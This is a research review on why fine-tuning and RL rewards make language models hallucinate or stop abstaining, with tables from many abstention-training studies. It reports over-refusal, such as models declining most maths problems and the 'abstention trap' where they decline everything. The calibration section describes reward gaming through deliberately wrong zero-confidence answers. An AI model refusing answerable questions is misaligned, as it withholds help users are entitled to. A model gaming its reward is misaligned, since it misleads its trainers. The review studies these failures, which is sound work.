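Researchers disagree about why models hallucinate after supervised fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues blame training that makes a model answer every question, while Kang and colleagues blame the targets that developers give for unfamiliar questions. One test is to change the targets and keep the loss the same. If the model then declines the questions it can't answer, the data contribute more to the problem than the loss does.

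Teaching a model to abstain is meant to prevent wrong answers to questions it couldn't reliably answer before training. But a model that learns to decline these questions may also decline others it could have answered correctly.

### Relabelling the questions a model never gets right

The best-known method comes from Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*. Wei and colleagues used a version of it as a baseline for TruthRL:

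1. Sample 256 answers from the model to each training question.
2. If none is correct, treat the question as beyond the model's knowledge.
3. Replace the reference answer to that question with "I don't know", and leave the other answers alone.
4. Fine-tune the model on the result with the ordinary SFT loss.

Zhang and colleagues sampled only one answer per question. The main version of their method also kept every correct answer and added "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it. Wei and colleagues' baseline is closer to a variant of that method that replaced the answer with a phrase such as "It is not known".

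The number of samples affects which questions are labelled unknown. With one sample, a question that the model gets right 70% of the time has a 30% chance of being labelled unknown. With 256 samples, a question that it gets right only 1% of the time has a 92% chance of keeping its answer in the training data, so fine-tuning still trains the model to answer many questions it would nearly always get wrong.

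The table gives right and wrong answers as shares of all questions, averaged over the four TruthRL benchmarks.

| Model and setting | Before (right / wrong) | Plain SFT | R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, without retrieval | 32.1% / 53.1% | 24.8% / 75.2% | 19.9% / 33.5% |
| Qwen, without retrieval | 22.7% / 61.4% | 21.3% / 78.7% | 9.8% / 11.3% |
| Llama, with retrieval | 37.7% / 54.1% | 41.1% / 58.9% | 40.1% / 48.8% |
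| Qwen, with retrieval | 38.6% / 46.5% | 40.9% / 59.1% | 37.7% / 35.6% |

Fine-tuning on new targets makes the models abstain again. Without retrieval, Llama's hallucination rate fell from 53.1% to 33.5% and Qwen's from 61.4% to 11.3%. But Llama also lost more than a third of its right answers, and Qwen, which declined 79% of the questions, lost more than half.

R-Tuning's relabelled data taught Llama something about which questions to decline, even though its accuracy on the questions it attempted barely changed, from 37.7% before training to 37.3% after. A model that declined at random would also keep the same accuracy on attempted questions, because it would lose right and wrong answers in proportion. But comparing Llama before and after R-Tuning is a little unfair to the method. Its training targets, like those of plain SFT, were bare answers without reasoning, and this lowered accuracy.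 After plain SFT, Llama got only 24.8% right. If that model had declined at random as often as the R-Tuning model did, it would have answered 13.2% of questions correctly and 40.2% incorrectly. The R-Tuning model answered 19.9% correctly and 33.5% incorrectly.

With retrieval, Llama's hallucination rate fell by only 5.3 points. Perhaps with the documents in the prompt, the model answered more questions correctly at least once in 256 samples, which would have left fewer questions to relabel.

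Another of Wei and colleagues' baselines uses the ordinary SFT loss but trains the model on its own reasoning instead of bare answers. For questions beyond the model's knowledge, the reasoning ends in "I don't know". With retrieval, Qwen became more accurate and hallucinated less, with right answers rising from 38.6% to 41.1% and wrong answers falling from 46.5% to 30.2%. Llama's results hardly changed.

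### Declining too much, and the wrong questions

Wei and colleagues also tested the R-Tuning version of Llama, which they had trained only on factual questions, on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. It declined to answer 91.3% of the problems and got only 2.4% right, although the original model could solve most of them.

On CRAG's comparison questions, the same method instead made the model decline less often, from 10.7% before training to 5.8% after, and answer wrongly more often, from 39.8% to 43.7%. The labelling rule may explain this. A model choosing between two options will usually pick the right one at least once in 256 attempts, so the rule would almost never mark such a question as unknown, even if the model knows little about either option.

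In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) call needless abstention "over-refusal". They cite an earlier experiment in which relabelling cut accuracy on TriviaQA from 45.05% to 28.57%, and suggest two causes.

One problem is that similar questions can get opposite labels. The model may name one minor politician's birthplace correctly and get another's wrong, even though its internal representations of the two questions are almost the same. Training it to answer the first and say "I don't know" to the second then also makes it more likely to abstain on the first.

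Labels fixed before training can also become wrong during it. Developers decide beforehand which questions the model can answer, but SFT changes what it can answer. A question that the model failed at the start may become answerable halfway through, perhaps because the model has learned the expected format, yet it is still trained to decline. To look for this effect, Zhu and colleagues ran a "rehearsal" in which they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the questions it already answered best, then tested it again on all the others. The model improved on 69% of the MMLU questions for which it had originally given the correct letter a probability below 0.5.

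That figure probably overstates the problem, because any rise in probability counted as an improvement, even if the model still preferred a wrong letter. On TriviaQA, where the model must write the answer itself, only about 12% of the low-scoring questions improved. Stale labels therefore do cause some over-refusal on open questions, but possibly only a little.

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, CRaFT, drops the failed questions on which the model improved in rehearsal. It assigns "I don't know" to the remaining failed questions on which the model was least certain. It also keeps the known questions on which the model was most certain, with their answers. Zhu and colleagues trained one Llama 3 8B model on MMLU and another on TriviaQA, and tested the second on Natural Questions as well. The table shows the right and wrong answers.

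| Method | MMLU (right / wrong) | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, no training | 66.8% / 33.1% | 66.8% / 33.2% | 40.3% / 59.7% |
| Prompt that allows "I don't know" | 50.0% / 17.0% | 53.9% / 20.8% | 31.1% / 38.6% |
| Plain SFT | 69.5% / 30.5% | 55.0% / 38.1% | 21.0% / 48.5% |
| Relabelling by correctness | 63.9% / 21.6% | 45.4% / 13.2% | 17.2% / 25.6% |
| CRaFT | 53.3% / 9.6% | 43.5% / 10.9% | 19.0% / 27.5% |

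CRaFT didn't restore the lost right answers on the two datasets it trained on. Compared with simple relabelling, it gave up another 10.6 points of accuracy on MMLU to remove 12 points of wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues judge the trade with a score that works out as

$$\text{score} = A_{\text{new}} - H_{\text{new}}\,\frac{A_{\text{old}}}{H_{\text{old}}},$$

where $A$ and $H$ are the shares of right and wrong answers. A model that declines at random scores zero. CRaFT scores 34.0 on MMLU, against 20.4 for simple relabelling, and 21.5 against 18.8 on TriviaQA. The better choice of examples therefore made abstention more selective, even though the model became more cautious overall.

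The mix of training targets may also make the model abstain more often. Both relabelling methods used four "I don't know" targets for every answer, and that ratio alone pushes the average probability of abstaining on the training questions towards 80%.

### Removing the part of an answer that is wrong

R-Tuning treats each answer as a whole, which suits trivia but loses the correct parts of a long answer that contains one mistake. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to parts of answers. Like Becker and colleagues' Recall Rewrite, HALT is meant to keep each training target within what the model can produce, but it starts from the model's own response.

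The pretrained model first answers a training prompt after seeing four examples. The researchers split its answer into fragments, such as single claims, reasoning steps or lines of code, and a larger model checks them against reference material. In a biography, where the claims don't depend on each other, they delete the false ones. In mathematics, medicine and coding, they replace everything from the first error onwards with "Unsure from here". For example, one problem is to find what fraction of a rectangle is covered by a triangle with the same base and height. If the model makes an error after finding the triangle's area, the training target gives that area and ends with "Unsure from here".

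Developers can adjust how cautious the model is. Franzmeyer and colleagues sample five answers to each prompt and build the training target from a better or a worse one. A worse answer has more to remove, so the resulting target trains the model to stop sooner.

A single Llama 3 70B model, trained with HALT on all four subjects at the most cautious setting used, got an average of 87% of its fragments correct, compared with 51% for the standard model, which was trained on the reference answers. But the HALT model supplied only 25% of the correct fragments that complete answers needed, about 53% of what the standard model supplied. If those averages described a single task needing 100 fragments, the standard model would give about 47 right and 45 wrong, and the HALT model about 25 right and 4 wrong.

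They also trained separate models for each subject and compared them by F1, the harmonic mean of correctness and completeness.

| Llama 3 70B, F1 | Biographies | Mathematics | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Answer fully or abstain | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Answers shortened at random | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| HALT | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

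Partial answers keep much of what a model loses by withholding the whole answer, especially in coding. Outside biographies, though, HALT scores about the same as standard fine-tuning, so its main effect is to make answers more correct but less complete. That can still be useful when a wrong line does more harm than a missing one.

The improvement in correctness seems to come from removing errors from the model's own answers and marking where it should stop. Training on the model's own text isn't enough to produce it. When Franzmeyer and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B on the best of five of its own answers, with the errors left in, its correctness in mathematics, medicine and coding was 2 to 5 points lower than when they trained it on reference answers.

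In another version of HALT, the training target keeps the doubtful fragments and marks them "Uncertain". For the 70B model, the unmarked fragments were about as reliable as HALT's ordinary output, and the whole response was about as complete as after standard training. This version loses less information, but the reader has to judge the marked fragments. The test excluded biographies because a model could add doubtful claims about a person endlessly.

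### Training on terms that do not exist

Relabelling requires first finding out what a particular model knows. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026) avoid this step in *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models* by training on questions about invented terms. They checked 676 such terms against three search engines and a large pretraining corpus. Each question about an invented term also includes a real one, and the target answer explains the real term and states that the other doesn't seem to exist. No model can have learned the invented terms in pretraining, so the same targets suit every model and remain correct as models improve.

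Their experiment compared two training mixtures of equal size. The control mixture had 68,856 ordinary instruction examples, and the other replaced 8,961 of these, about 13%, with examples from the new dataset, HypoTermInstruct. They fine-tuned base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B on both mixtures under 100 random training settings, which gave 800 runs in 400 matched pairs. The table shows the median change within pairs, in points.

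| Model | Questions about invented terms | FactScore | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | +0.19 | +0.39 | −0.26 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | +1.15 | +0.86 | −0.26 |
| Gemma, base | +24.95 | +0.69 | −0.35 |
| Gemma, instruction-tuned | +25.91 | +0.61 | −0.31 |

The test questions used new invented terms from topics left out of training, so Gemma learned more than a list of words to reject. But FactScore, which measures the share of supported claims in biographies of real people, rose by less than a point in every case. Gemma improved no more than Llama on biographies, despite its large gain on invented terms. A model can recognize that a name is new and still be unable to tell which details it knows about a real person.

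On questions about real terms, the share of substantive answers rose slightly, because explicit admissions of ignorance rose by 0.10 to 1.84 points while responses that failed to mention the terms fell by more. Scores on a safety test fell by 0.46 to 2.29 points, but the drop was significant only in the base models.

### Changing the loss instead

Other researchers keep targets that the model doesn't know and reduce the pressure to reproduce them. In SEAL, from Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, the model's vocabulary gains a special rejection token. Whenever the model's most probable next token differs from the target $y_t$, part of the target probability moves to the rejection token:

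$$\alpha_t = \tau\left(1 - \frac{p_\theta(y_t)}{\max_w p_\theta(w)}\right).$$

Here $p_\theta(w)$ is the model's probability for token $w$ given the prompt and the answer so far, and $\tau$, normally 0.5, is the largest share of the target probability that can move from the correct token to rejection. If the correct token has a probability of 10% and the most likely token has 40%, then $\alpha_t = 0.5 \times (1 - 0.25) = 0.375$. The training target is then 62.5% on the correct token and 37.5% on rejection. If the correct token is the most likely one, $\alpha_t$ is zero and an extra term in the loss penalizes rejection.

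Because $\alpha_t$ depends on the current model, it changes during training and doesn't become outdated as a fixed label can. But the formula also implies that once the model has memorised a training answer, that example no longer teaches it to reject anything.

In its main form, SEAL never abstains. At test time it hides the rejection token and searches over eight candidate answers at a time, avoiding those with high rejection probabilities. For Llama 3 8B, average accuracy over four sets of short questions was 36.7% before fine-tuning, 35.2% after plain SFT and 38.6% with SEAL. Accuracy was 37.1% with the new loss but no search, so the loss accounts for about 1.9 of the 3.4 points gained over plain SFT. In biographies, the factuality score fell from 33.0 to 25.0 with plain SFT and to 29.7 with SEAL.

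Huang and colleagues also let the model output the rejection token, which they converted into a refusal. Across several values of $\tau$, this version declined more unknown questions than R-Tuning and answered more known ones correctly. This result is evidence that the loss affects how well a model learns to abstain, even if the ordinary loss can also teach abstention.

PRISM, by Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, changes the loss only on words that state facts. An automatic process gives each sentence in the training data a risk of being unsupported, and a sentence that relies on a riskier one inherits the higher risk. For a fact-bearing token with risk $r$, the method adds a term proportional to

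$$-r\log\bigl(1-p_\theta(y_t)\bigr),$$

which grows as the model becomes more certain of the target. Ordinary SFT pushes the token's probability up, and this term pushes back. Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation also preserves probability for rival answers, but it takes the proportions from an earlier copy of the model.

The extra term applies only if the target is the model's most probable option and would remain so after its probability was multiplied by $1-r$ and the remainder shared among the alternatives. Suppose the target has a probability of 80%, the next most probable option has 5%, and the risk $r$ is 0.5. The target would drop to 40% and the alternative would rise to 15%, so the term applies. If the alternative started at 15%, it would rise to 45% and exceed the target, so the term would not apply. Nor does it apply when the risk is exactly 1, because the target's probability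 would fall to zero. The most doubtful statements can therefore receive ordinary SFT.

Xu and colleagues compared NOVA, which filters out training examples unfamiliar to the model, with methods that change the loss. All the methods started from the same conversations. The table gives averages over three factual tests and four general ones.

| Training | Qwen3 4B (factual / general) | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
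|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 74.0 / 75.4 | 73.0 / 73.9 | 71.5 / 47.3 |
| NOVA (data) | 74.4 / 74.1 | 74.9 / 77.8 | 67.2 / 49.1 |
| SEAL (loss) | 73.0 / 76.1 | 75.0 / 77.2 | 71.4 / 47.0 |
| PRISM (loss) | 74.5 / 77.1 | 75.7 / 77.8 | 72.9 / 48.0 |

PRISM has the highest factual average for each model, but some of the differences are tiny. On Qwen3 4B, giving the extra term a weight of 0.1 improved both averages, while a weight of 0.01 lowered both and a weight of 1 lowered the general one. If a weight of 0.1 helps, a weight of 0.01 shouldn't do worse than leaving the term out, so differences of about a point may be noise. The factual tests supply reference text or retrieved passages, and Xu and colleagues don't report how often the models abstained, so their results concern overconfident answers more than the ability to say "I don't know".

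### Does abstention carry over to new subjects?

SFT can teach a model to abstain, and the model can do so selectively on questions like those in training. Zhang and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over to other tasks. Their results for LLaMA 13B allow a rough check of this claim. They trained the model on some subjects from a dataset, using the variant that replaces answers, and tested it on both those subjects and others.

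| Dataset and subjects | Questions answered | Of those, right | Right answers over all questions, plain SFT → R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, trained | 44.0% | 87.1% | 66.5% → 38.3% |
| ParaRel, new | 30.2% | 76.1% | 41.8% → 23.0% |
| MMLU, trained | 42.5% | 57.5% | 43.0% → 24.4% |
| MMLU, new | 48.3% | 67.3% | 51.2% → 32.5% |

Selective abstention carried over to new subjects, where the trained model's answers were still much more reliable than plain SFT's. But the model also abstained needlessly, declining some questions that the original model had answered correctly. On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, it declined 17% of such questions on trained subjects and 40% on new ones. On MMLU, it declined 43% and 37%, respectively.

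Zhang and colleagues also report that this variant refused at least 97% of questions with no answer, such as why mice can catch cats. But they used only the unanswerable questions from those tests, so a model that refused everything odd or unfamiliar would have done just as well.

Transfer was worse in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. After training on TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B scored −0.1 on Natural Questions with simple relabelling and 0.4 with CRaFT, where zero means declining at random. The original model scored 5.0 when it was simply told that it could say "I don't know". These scores are measured against the original model, so they also include the accuracy lost in fine-tuning. The GSM8K result is the most extreme failure, though mathematics is very different from factual recall.

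Even if a model learns to abstain, later fine-tuning may undo this. *Know the Unknown* (2024) reports that models trained to recognise uncertainty often lose the ability to reject unknown questions when developers fine-tune them again on ordinary question-answering data. We would expect this from the gradient of the SFT loss if the later data contained no "I don't know" answers.

### A comparison that would separate the data from the loss

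Most of these experiments change several things at once. R-Tuning changes the targets, but Wei and colleagues' version also replaces reasoning with bare answers. SEAL changes both the loss and the search for an answer. A fairer experiment would keep the starting model, the questions, the answer format and the amount of training the same, and vary only the targets and the loss. One set of targets would answer every question, and the other would replace the answers the model doesn't know with "I don't know". Each set would be used with the ordinary loss and with one like SEAL's.

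Two more runs would help explain the result. One would assign the same number of "I don't know" targets at random, as Kang and colleagues did, to test whether it matters which examples get them. The other would update the labels several times during training, to measure how much harm stale labels do.

The models should then be compared when they answer the same share of questions, on both trained and new subjects. Otherwise the most cautious model will seem to hallucinate least. If training on relabelled data with the ordinary loss gave as many right answers as the modified loss at every share of questions answered, the usual SFT targets would be the main problem. If the modified loss still gave more right answers, even if only on new subjects, better targets alone would not be enough.

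## Whether reinforcement learning avoids the problem

The errors at issue are wrong answers to questions that the model can't answer reliably and might otherwise have declined. SFT might remove abstention because the model copies better-informed writers, who seldom say "I don't know", or because only correct answers count in training. Reinforcement learning (RL) helps distinguish these explanations because it gives the model no target to copy. If imitation were the whole problem, RL that rewards only correct answers should leave abstention mostly intact.

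### How GRPO compares answers

Wei and colleagues trained their TruthRL models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model generates a group of $G$ answers, and a larger model grades each one against the reference. GRPO turns the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ into "advantages":

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A separate penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

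Suppose a group has two answers, "I don't know" and a wrong name. Under the binary reward, both get −1. Neither differs from the mean, so both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Under the ternary reward, "I don't know" gets 0 and the wrong name gets −1. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so their advantages are +1 and −1.

With the binary reward, an abstention scores below average in any group that contains a correct answer and average in every other group. No group therefore makes abstention more probable, much as the SFT loss never raises the probability of a phrase that is never a target. With the ternary reward, a group of $G$ responses with $c$ correct and $w$ wrong answers has a mean reward of $(c-w)/G$. An abstention earns 0, so its advantage is positive whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. Wei and colleagues say that every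 group with a correct answer discourages abstention, but by their own formula a group with one correct answer, three wrong ones and an abstention encourages it.

### What the two rewards did

The table gives right and wrong answers as shares of all questions, averaged over the four TruthRL benchmarks.

| Model and setting | Before (right / wrong) | Plain SFT | Binary reward | Ternary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
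| Llama, with retrieval | 37.7% / 54.1% | 41.1% / 58.9% | 52.2% / 47.7% | 44.4% / 18.8% |
| Llama, without retrieval | 32.1% / 53.1% | 24.8% / 75.2% | 36.7% / 63.3% | 31.0% / 20.5% |
| Qwen, with retrieval | 38.6% / 46.5% | 40.9% / 59.1% | 47.9% / 50.1% | 37.6% / 14.6% |
| Qwen, without retrieval | 22.7% / 61.4% | 21.3% / 78.7% | 28.6% / 70.6% | 18.6% / 12.9% |

The binary reward cut abstention to 2% or less in every row, so a model can stop saying "I don't know" without being trained to imitate answers. In three rows, accuracy and hallucination both rose, as they did under SFT with retrieval. In the fourth, Llama with retrieval, hallucination fell because accuracy rose by 14.5 points and abstention had started at only 8.2%. Binary RL still raised accuracy much more than SFT did.

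The ternary reward gives up some of that accuracy. Compared with the binary reward, Llama's right answers fell by 7.8 points with retrieval and 5.7 without, while its wrong answers fell by 28.9 and 42.8 points. Llama also chose well when to answer, and with retrieval 70% of the answers it attempted were right, up from 41% before training.

This caution generalized to other kinds of question better than R-Tuning's did. The R-Tuning model had declined to answer most of the GSM8K mathematics problems, while the ternary model declined 2.7% and got 84.6% right. On CRAG's comparison questions, wrong answers fell from 39.8% before training to 16.5% after it.

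### Refusals also disappear in mathematics training

Developers most often use correctness-only RL to improve reasoning. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models this way on about 40,000 competition problems, using PPO, an older algorithm. They then tested the models on unanswerable word problems, such as ones with a missing condition. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of these before training and 8% after. The other three models declined 1% or less after training.

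Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded "I don't know" on those. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its GSM8K accuracy was 85%, compared with 90% after ordinary RL. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly changed when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable and needed 30%.

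Shi and colleagues also report that the skill spread from mathematics to factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. The same model's refusal rate on these questions rose from 9% to 99%. But all the factual questions in their tests were unanswerable, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%. Noticing that a problem lacks a condition is also a different skill from noticing that one doesn't know somebody's birthplace.

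### The confidence threshold in a reward

As with a penalized benchmark, any reward for abstaining implies a confidence above which answering pays. If a right answer earns $R$, a wrong one costs $L$ and an abstention earns $a$, the model should answer when its probability $p$ of being right satisfies

$$p > \frac{a+L}{R+L}.$$

TruthRL's ternary reward has $R = L = 1$ and $a = 0$, so the threshold is 50%.

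Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with PPO on MMLU and TriviaQA under two reward schemes. Both gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. The first also gave −3 for abstaining, so answering has the higher expected reward whenever the probability $p$ of being right is above zero. The second gave 0 for abstaining, so answering has the higher expected reward only when $2p - 3(1-p) > 0$, or when $p$ is above 60%. A blind guess among four options has an expected reward of $2 \times 0.25 - 3 \times 0.75 = -1.75$, which is better than abstaining under the first scheme but worse under the second. As questions became less familiar, models trained under the first scheme increasingly guessed, while those trained under the second increasingly abstained.

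Wei and colleagues varied the abstention reward for Llama on CRAG with retrieval. At a reward of −0.5, which implies a confidence threshold of 25% for answering, Llama answered 57.7% of questions correctly and 26.9% incorrectly. At 0, it answered 56.6% correctly and 19.4% incorrectly. At +0.5, which implies a threshold of 75%, it answered 50.5% correctly and 15.8% incorrectly.

Smaller models can react far more strongly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained two of them on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

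| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Granite 2B (right / wrong / abstained) | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8% / 48.6% / 6.6% | 65.4% / 27.3% / 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41% |

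With a neutral reward, Qwen gave about as many wrong answers as before training, and its share of right answers fell by 10 percentage points. With a reward of 0.3, Granite stopped answering. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance, but Granite's jump from 7% to 78% abstention is far too large to be.

RL also can't reward a response that the model never produces. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite declined to answer 0.03% of the time before training, and it never declined after RL with an abstention reward of −0.25. To get around this, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned it with "I don't know" as the target on a random 30% of questions. After RL with an abstention reward of −0.5, it then declined 39% of the time. It got 35% right and 26% wrong, compared with 66% and 34% after RL alone, so right answers fell by 31 points and wrong answers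 by 8.

### Models that learn to decline everything

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison of rewards, training on 19,200 examples from Natural Questions. These are the shares of right and wrong answers on that dataset's test questions.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B (right / wrong) | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% / 55.3% | 23.0% / 44.5% |
| Plain SFT | 40.0% / 60.0% | 30.1% / 69.9% |
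| Binary reward | 56.3% / 43.7% | 37.0% / 63.0% |
| Ternary reward | 34.9% / 11.5% | 11.9% / 5.1% |
| KARL | 42.7% / 16.7% | 26.3% / 24.2% |

SFT and the binary reward again eliminated abstention. The ternary reward reduced the number of correct answers more than it did in TruthRL, and Qwen lost about half of its correct answers. With small training batches, the model trained with the ternary reward soon abstained on every question. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and each one pushes the model towards abstaining. Once every answer in every group is "I don't know", the rewards are identical, the advantages are zero and learning stops.

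KARL rewards abstention if none of the group's answers is correct and penalizes it otherwise. In its first stage, half the questions use the binary reward. KARL keeps more right answers than the plain ternary reward, but it isn't clearly better for every weighting of wrong answers against right ones. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, Qwen scores 6.8 points per 100 questions with the plain ternary reward and 2.1 with KARL. As with R-Tuning's labels, one lucky answer is enough for abstention to count as a mistake.

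*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for such collapses. Suppose the model answers with probability $\pi$ and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$. Its expected reward is $\pi\,[p - \lambda(1-p)]$, and the derivative with respect to the logit that controls answering is

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,[p - \lambda(1-p)].$$

The derivative approaches zero as $\pi$ does. The pull of the penalty that should return the model to its starting point contains the same factor, $\pi(1-\pi)$, so it also fades. If answering every question would lose points on average, and different questions share the parameters that control declining, training on hard questions can make the model decline easy ones too.

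Che and colleagues confirmed this on Qwen2.5 1.5B, using a training mixture built to meet these conditions. On 500 held-out questions of the kind it could answer, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps. When they forced it to answer, it still got 94–97% right. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run with a 7B model, the probability of answering fell just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

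They also show that GRPO can change the threshold. Take a group with one answer, which earns $r$, and $G-1$ abstentions, which earn 0. The mean is $r/G$ and the standard deviation is $|r|\sqrt{G-1}/G$, so the answer's advantage is

$$\frac{r - r/G}{|r|\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \pm\sqrt{G-1},$$

with the sign of $r$. The size of the penalty has cancelled out. A developer who sets $\lambda = 4.5$ wants the model to answer only above 82% confidence, but when answers are rare, GRPO trains it to answer above 50%. TruthRL's threshold was 50% already, so this distortion doesn't affect it. Che and colleagues add that TruthRL's training data may not have met the conditions for collapse. Gao and colleagues' data did meet the first one, since Llama gave more wrong answers than right ones before training.

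For agents that search the web, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) sets a separate reward for refusing each question. The reward is one minus the model's estimated chance of success, less a penalty meant to prevent collapse.

### Rewarding stated confidence

A trainer who picks one threshold picks it for every later user, including those for whom a wrong answer costs more or less. The alternative is to make the model always answer and reward it for stating its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) do this in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. If the model states confidence $q$, the reward is

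$$\mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}} - (q - \mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}})^2,$$

where $\mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is $p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$. Its derivative with respect to $q$ is $2(p-q)$, so honest confidence, $q = p$, is best. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

The reward needs both terms because, with the squared term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. The logarithmic score has the same weakness even with the correctness term added. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would earn $0.5 + \log 0.5 = -0.19$ on average, while a deliberate error stated with 0% confidence would earn 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence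 calibration* (2026) reports such gaming on practical datasets under a wider family of rewards.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward for both correctness and calibrated confidence, using HotpotQA questions from which they had sometimes removed the relevant paragraphs. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% under a correctness-only reward, and calibration error was 3 points instead of 37. On six other datasets, the correctness-only reward raised calibration error from the base model's 40 points to 46, while the new reward lowered it to 21. The model still answers every question, so 37.9% of its HotpotQA answers are wrong unless someone discards those below a confidence threshold. Che and colleagues recommend this arrangement because a confidence report can't collapse in the way abstention does, although in their own experiments they measured confidence from the model's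 internal state, not from its words.

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) bases its reward on agreement between answers. The model samples ten answers to each question and labels each one "sure" or "unsure", and a smaller model groups answers with the same meaning. A "sure" answer earns a reward if its group contains at least five answers, and an "unsure" answer earns one if its group contains fewer. Correct answers earn a separate reward, because a model could otherwise earn a high reward by being consistently wrong. An and Xu trained Llama 3 8B on ParaRel and counted "unsure" as an abstention. Their reliability score measures how well the trained model answers the questions that the original model got right and declines the rest.

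| Method | ParaRel (trained) | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning (SFT) | 79.0 | 49.5 | 43.5 | 39.5 |
| Known/unknown labels from agreement, SFT | 76.6 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 31.0 |
| The same labels, RL | 73.9 | 65.0 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
| Confidence reward for each answer, RL | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |

SFT was slightly better on the dataset used for training, and RL was much better on the other three.

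### Answers that are hard to check

All these rewards depend on a grader that recognises a right answer. When Wei and colleagues replaced their model-based grader with a simple rule-based one, Llama answered 3.6% of CRAG questions wrongly and essentially none correctly, and declined the rest. Presumably the rules had rejected correct answers with unexpected wording, so answering earned less reward on average than declining.

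Long answers are harder still, because a biography can contain dozens of claims. Kang and colleagues gave +2 for each true claim and −3 for each false one, so including a claim raises the expected score only if it is more than 60% likely to be true. Checking every claim during RL was too slow, so they trained a reward model to predict the score. When they trained the reward model on GPT-3.5's responses, it overrated claims about unfamiliar subjects. When they trained it on responses from Llama 2 7B, the model it was built on, the scores for such subjects were mostly low, and it learned to score them appropriately low. In biographies, the share of claims that were true was 47% after SFT, 53% after RL with the first reward model and 64% with the second. For plots of books and films, the corresponding shares were 45%, 54% and 80%.

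Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) use probes instead of an external grader in *Features as Rewards*. They train the probes on Gemma 3 12B's internal state to detect doubtful claims and to score the model's attempts to retract or correct them. They report 58% less hallucination, but only 10 points of that come from the trained model writing fewer false claims before any correction. The other 48 depend on running the probes and inserting corrections while the model is in use. That leaves little evidence that RL alone makes long answers much more truthful.

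### Separating the reward from the model's own samples

TruthRL's binary and ternary runs both trained on fresh samples from the model and differed only in the reward, so the reward must account for the difference in abstention. It is harder to say how much RL gains from using the model's own samples. Three of Wei and colleagues' runs, which used Llama with retrieval, help answer this. The first two runs favour "I don't know" on the same questions, the ones the model had failed in all 256 attempts.

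| Training | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the model's own reasoning | 37.7% | 53.5% |
| RL, abstention rewarded only on those questions | 50.0% | 38.3% |
| RL, ternary reward on every question | 44.4% | 18.8% |

With the same labels, RL produced 12 percentage points more right answers and 15 points fewer wrong ones than SFT. But SFT trained repeatedly on a fixed set of good responses, while RL kept sampling new ones and also learned from the bad ones. Learning from bad responses may not be enough by itself. Direct preference optimization, which trains on fixed pairs of better and worse responses, left 51.1% wrong. Three further rounds with newly built pairs lowered that to 31.7%, but a fourth raised it to 42.8%.

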